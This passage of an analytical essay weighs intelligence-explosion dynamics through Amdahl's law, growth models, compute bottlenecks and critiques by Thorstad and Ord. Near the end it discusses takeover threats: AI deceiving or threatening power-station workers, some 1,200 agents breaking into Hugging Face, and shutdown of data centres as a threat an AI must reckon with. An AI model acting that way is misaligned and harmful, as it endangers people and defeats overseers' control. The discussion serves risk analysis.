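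Such tests are hard to build. Before their bug-fixing experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own scoring program and tried it on 50 fixes they knew were correct, and it rejected 23 of them. A self-improving agent would have spent its time learning to score well on a faulty test. The researchers could find the fault because they already had the right answers, which nobody has for a new research question. Hyperagents have the same problem, because they learned to review papers from decisions that human reviewers had already made. They could learn to agree with those reviewers, but the test didn't reward them for judging research better than the reviewers did.

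Choosing problems is the third job that people have kept. Gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June essay lists choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach has failed as human strengths for now. This may not last. The same summary reports that when Anthropic compared ways to continue a research session, its best model's choice of next step beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These percentages depend on who judged which step was better. Choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study for a year, but it is still a kind of research judgement.

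## How far a part that still needs people would slow the feedback loop

If AI did everything in AI research except choose the problems and judge the results, research could go only as fast as people did those two jobs. That might be twice today's pace or a hundred times, depending on how much of the work the two jobs make up and whether their share keeps falling. Chip supply can also hold research back, because experiments need chips and people still run the factories that make them.

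### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same algebra to people working with AI. Say AI takes over a share *p* of a project and does it *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at the old speed. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so

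speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI can now do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. That part takes 0.9 days, but people still need 10 days for theirs, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times as fast as before. If AI can do 99 days' worth, the project takes 1.99 days and runs about 50 times as fast.

If AI automates a share *p* of the work, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the AI gets. That limit is 10 when 90% of the work is automated and 100 when 99% is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Once AI is fast, capability matters far more. If AI does 90% of the work at 100 times human speed, the speed-up is 9.2. Making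 the AI another ten times faster raises that only to 9.9, while raising the automated share to 99% at the original speed raises it to 50.

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster would make progress 50 times faster. Under the formula, that requires waiting for experiments to take up only about 2% of a project at ordinary speed. That share now looks too low, because a training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If a company spends a year on a new model and three months of that on the training run, even an unlimited speed-up of everything else only cuts the year to three months. Companies can improve a finished model repeatedly instead of training a new one, or find methods that need less training, but nobody knows how much of the wait this can avoid.

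The ceiling that Amdahl's law puts on the speedup applies only if the mix of work stays the same, and a laboratory whose people were overloaded would change the mix. Instead of asking a senior researcher which of a hundred ideas to try, it could have AI try all of them on a small scale and send the best three for review. This uses a lot of AI work to save a little human judgement, which makes sense once AI work is cheap enough and there are chips to spare.

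### When the human share keeps shrinking

Suppose AI does its part so quickly that only the human part takes noticeable time. If people do a tenth of the work, research runs ten times as fast as before, and if they do a twentieth, it runs twenty times as fast. So if the human share halves every year, the pace doubles every year, even though research never stops needing people.

The halvings might also speed up, because faster research would automate the remaining work sooner. If every halving takes the same amount of research progress, each one takes half as long as the one before. The first might take a year, the next six months and the next three, and the human share would approach zero within two years. If each halving needs twice as much progress as the last, they continue at one a year. If each needs more than twice as much, they slow down.

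Which of these is closest to the truth depends on how hard the last tasks are to automate, and Chan and colleagues found no data on that. They cite a model by the economist Tom Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads has risen rapidly, but this is weak evidence about the last tasks, since companies presumably automate the easier ones first.

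Liang doubts that human effort will decline gradually to nothing. His model treats a job as a series of decisions, and the AI can't predict what the person wants for some share of them. People have to specify those decisions, check the output and correct errors, so a job twice as large takes twice as much of their time. A better AI lowers the effort per decision, but total effort stays proportional to the size of the job until the AI needs no help. Effort then drops suddenly to a small fixed amount.

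Proportional effort is a smaller obstacle to an explosion than it sounds, because more capable agents can need less human effort per decision. In Liang's simulations, moderately unfamiliar jobs took 0.84 units of human effort per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a more capable one. The same people could therefore do more than twice as much work with the better agent, and each further reduction would multiply their output again. Liang makes clear that the simulations illustrate his assumptions and don't test them. He also accepts that an AI that learned during a job could break the proportionality, and he thinks this is the most likely way for his framework to fail.

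### A model of the feedback loop

Amdahl's law takes the AI's speed as given. In an intelligence explosion, research improves the AI that does the research. Economists have a simple model for this, adapted from work on innovation in general:

*g* = *c* · *E*^*λ* · *S*^(−*β*)

Here *S* is the level of AI software, *g* is its growth rate, *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how strongly growth responds to effort. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, each doubling of *S* halves the growth rate for the same effort.

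Suppose AI supplies all the effort, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research. Choosing the units so that *E* = *S* gives

*g* = *c* · *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

As the software improves, growth speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*, slows down if *λ* is smaller, and continues at a steady rate if they are equal.

If research also needs a fixed amount of human work that nothing can replace, *E* can't rise above some constant. Once *E* levels off, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(−*β*), so d*S*/d*t* is proportional to *S*^(1 − *β*). In the long run, *S* then grows only in proportion to *t*^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, *S* grows linearly, so if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two years and the third takes four.

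The same difficulty in finding ideas is therefore compatible with an explosion or a slowdown, depending on whether effort grows. Chan and colleagues use the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which must be above 1 for growth to speed up after full automation. They report central estimates from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the areas the 90% interval includes values well below 1.

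Across the three areas, *λ* averages 1.40 and *β* averages 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a present doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues find that nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, provided AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down.

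A *λ* of 1.40 is odd, since it means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually assume *λ* is at most 1. But reducing both exponents in proportion, so that *λ* is 1 and *β* is about 0.72, only lengthens the time to reach a tenfold pace from about a year and a half to about two years. A more serious problem is that the estimates come from a period when computing power was growing very fast. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, help mainly at large scale. Some of the apparent return on research may therefore come from having more chips, and *r* would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

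### Substitutes and complements

Most plausible cases lie between an AI that needs no other input and one that can't progress without a fixed amount of human work. Economists describe these cases with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one eventually stops further gains.

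The value of *σ* makes a large difference when one input grows a lot. Suppose AI labour and one other input have equal weight, and AI labour grows a millionfold while the other input stays fixed. Effective research effort then rises about 250,000-fold if *σ* is 2, rises a thousandfold if *σ* is 1, and does not quite double if *σ* is 0.5.

The other input could be human judgement, but the best available estimates concern computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when an explosion is possible with a fixed stock of chips. If labour and computing power are substitutes, the condition is still that *λ* exceeds *β*. If *σ* is exactly 1, the product of *λ* and labour's share must exceed *β*. With *λ* at 1.40 and a labour share of one half, the product is 0.70, which is below a *β* of 1.01, so growth slows down. If they are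 complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If firms respond to such a change by using far more computing power per researcher, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

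But larger models may need larger experiments. A laboratory that trains models a hundred times as big might need a hundred times as much computing power to test an idea properly. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input was the number of experiments the firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it would reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the new models in the same proportion.

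Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data consist of 27 observations, one for each firm and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that only 10% of its R&D computing power went to final training runs, which would make the ratio of research to training computing closer to nine to one. A constant-factor error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second estimate, because the assumption amounts to holding the number of large experiments fixed.

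The choice between the two versions depends mostly on whether small experiments predict what will work at large scale. Scaling laws are evidence that they sometimes do, and an AI better than people at such predictions would reduce the need for large runs. But a small test can't detect an improvement that appears only in a very large model.

### Measured acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the strength of the whole loop directly. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without more people, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when software improves. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is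 greater than 1.

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, since research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, which puts the third quantity at about 6.5. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

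Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that a more recent Claude model had made them four times as productive. If AI made almost no difference to their productivity in early 2025, that is a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough.

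However, the average could hide a recent rise. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain had come from the last four points, the return over that stretch would have been 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising but cannot say how fast. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

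Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. But whether the pace has doubled is a different question from whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. If AI did half of the work almost instantly and people did the rest, the pace could double and then stop accelerating. And a loop strong enough to sustain itself might not double the pace in its first months.

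### How short a cycle can become

AI companies improve their systems in discrete cycles, whereas the equation for *g* treats improvement as continuous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this difference affects how extreme growth can become. In the continuous model, *S* reaches infinity on a particular date when *λ* exceeds *β*. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many cycles fit before any date, so *S* stays finite however much each cycle adds. *S* can reach infinity by a particular date only if the length of the cycles shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

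Ord illustrates this with a scenario from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers who run on them do all the work of improving them. Once the computers are twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years. In reality, the time needed to build a chip factory would end the sequence early.

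Ord suggests that the loops in AI development take very different amounts of time: seconds for changes to a harness, months for a better way of training large models, and decades for a new method of printing chips. He thinks the shortest loops soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes, which fits the small gains from improving harnesses around a fixed model. He expects growth to speed up while the cycles get shorter, then settle at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off.

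Needing a person in every cycle might give the cycle a minimum length, but that minimum could be short. Suppose a company takes 100 days to produce each new version of its AI, including three days for people to review it, and each version is 5% better than the last. The AI improves by about 20% a year. If AI cuts the time for everything except the review to almost nothing, the company can produce about 120 versions a year. If each is still 5% better, the total improvement is more than 300-fold. The gains from each version would probably shrink long before then, but the three-day review alone would not prevent an explosion.

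Ord's argument therefore mostly concerns growth to infinity, which an intelligence explosion does not require. He stresses that steady progress at ten times the human pace would produce a decade's advances every year and could be very dangerous. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually explode. That warning applies to the 15% threshold, because a feedback loop could cross it and then weaken.

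### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. According to *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, Thorstad thinks such a claim needs a great deal of evidence and deserves very little confidence without it.

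One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Research on drugs and crops has needed more and more money to make the same progress, and he sees no reason why AI should be different. Even a small decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion in the feedback model, because better AI adds more AI researchers, whereas drug research has to get its extra researchers from elsewhere. If the AI researchers' total output grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, progress speeds up even though each researcher achieves less. This makes an explosion possible but not necessarily likely, since it depends on whether *λ* exceeds *β*. Diminishing returns are also only one of Thorstad's several reasons for doubt, so he does not need them to be decisive.

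Thorstad also argues that no process can run faster than its slowest component, so a single bottleneck would stop an intelligence explosion. This is too strong. Under Amdahl's law, a component that takes up 1% of the work still allows research to go up to 100 times as fast. His argument is stronger against *sustained* acceleration, which must end if some component never improves. But Ord and many others who take explosions seriously also expect the acceleration to end, and the disagreement is largely about how far AI advances first. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent philosophical criticism, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that rapid changes large enough to matter for safety are credible.

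### When the last part arrives

Amdahl's law makes a slow takeoff less certain than Hanson's premise that capable AI has many parts would suggest. That premise seems to imply a slow takeoff because AI will learn to handle some parts long before others. Suppose AI research consists of ten tasks that take people equal time, and AI takes them over one by one, doing each 100 times as fast as people.

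| Tasks automated | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 times |
| 8 | 5 times |
| 9 | 9 times |
| 10 | 100 times |

Automating the first five tasks only doubles the pace of research, while automating the last one raises it from 9 times the original pace to 100 times. Research with many parts can therefore start slowly and then speed up suddenly. The jump may come late, because the last task could be by far the hardest, but research would run nine times as fast in the meantime. The jump could also favour a single company. If one automated the last task a month before its rivals, it would do more than eight years' worth of research in that month, while each rival did nine months' worth. Its lead would be much smaller if computing power limited them all, or if rivals could easily copy the missing piece.

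Cunningham and colleagues describe a related pattern of "growth spurts". Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, training gets only twice as efficient and the spurt ends. Another can start if AI learns to improve the second process. Improving a process that is close to its natural limit won't help much either. For example, low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only get twice as fast.

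The jump is sharper still if nothing works until the last part is in place. Liang gives the example of a 100-step job in which one error ruins the result. If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the job only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90%. A slight improvement at each step takes the AI from useless on its own to mostly reliable.

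People can often fill in for the missing part by checking the work every few steps or making the one decision that the AI gets wrong, so an almost complete system is already valuable. This supports Christiano's expectation that slightly worse AI will have large effects before the transformative version exists. But a person can't fill in at a thousand times human speed, or for a million copies at once. People can therefore smooth the jump in AI's abilities much more than the jump in its speed.

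The number of parts alone therefore doesn't imply a slow takeoff. The hard parts must also make up a large share of the work, stay hard for a long time, and be impossible to replace with more AI work or a different method. The measurements above don't establish any of these conditions.

### Chips, power and factories

The physical infrastructure seems most certain to need people for some time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that computing power, energy and hardware could all limit a feedback loop, and that a loop does not imply runaway growth. Anthropic attaches a similar condition to its own forecast, saying that present trends point to an AI that can develop its own successor "given enough compute".

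New chips and data centres take years to plan and build, so a software explosion on the timescale that Chan and colleagues calculate would have to rely mainly on chips that already existed or were on order. Their estimates suggest that these chips could do the work of about 20 million human researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The central figure comes from dividing the ten trillion or so tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that AI agents use on a task that takes a researcher one working day. This assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. The same chips also have to serve customers and run experiments, so the number of useful researchers could be much smaller.

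Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better software cannot make up for a lack of chips. In their example, capability equals training computing power multiplied by the lower of software quality and computing power. With computing power at 100, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. The example shows why a software explosion could stall if new ideas help only at scale, though they do not claim that AI really works like this.

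The supply of chips can also grow as AI improves, because companies can spend the revenue from more capable AI on more chips. Total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires construction, which opponents can block. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In the longer run, AI might speed up robotics enough to automate chip production, which would remove people from this part too.

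Until robots can maintain power stations and make replacement chips, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply. An AI with long-term plans therefore has a reason to keep people alive at least that long. But this reason applies only if the AI plans well and cares about its own future. An AI that recklessly pursued a short-term goal, or that people used as a weapon, might cause a disaster that also destroyed it.

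Many catastrophes don't require an AI to run its own factories. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, using computers that people were already running. An AI could also pay, deceive or threaten the people who run its power supply, or work for a government or company that controls those people. Chan and colleagues warn that a small group with privileged access to very advanced AI could escape the usual checks on power. Such a group would still need power station workers, but dictatorships have held power while depending on such workers.

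The need for physical work can make some dangers worse. If AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, attackers gain more than defenders, because a virus copies itself while people still have to manufacture, transport and administer a vaccine.

People can still switch off the data centres an AI depends on, so the AI has to take that threat seriously. The threat is most useful early, when people know where the AI is running, recognise the danger and agree to act. Rapid software progress could end that early period before a shortage of chips slowed progress. Dependence on physical infrastructure is therefore a better obstacle to an AI replacing humanity than to an AI getting out of control.

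The main positions differ in what they expect to hold AI back, and hence in the takeoff they expect:

| Position | What would hold AI back | Pace | Local or broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Many parts, spread over many projects | Possibly very fast for the whole economy | Broad |
| Yudkowsky | A few missing insights, then very little | Very fast | Local |
| Byrnes | One undiscovered learning algorithm | At most two years from the first impressive results to superintelligence | Probably local |
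| Christiano | No single missing part, since slightly worse AI comes first | Gradual at first, with faster growth later | Broad |
| Drexler | Research tasks that still need people | Faster as AI takes over more tasks | Either |
| Thorstad | Harder ideas and any component that doesn't speed up | No sustained acceleration | Neither |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Whatever AI cannot yet improve | Not self-sustaining so far, with growth spurts possible | Large gaps between firms possible |
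| Chan and colleagues | Chips, data, hard tasks and long training runs | Tenfold in about 1.5 years after full automation, if nothing else intervenes | A small lead could become decisive |
| Ord | The minimum length of a cycle | Accelerating until cycles stop getting shorter, then fast but steady | A winner-take-all outcome becomes more likely |
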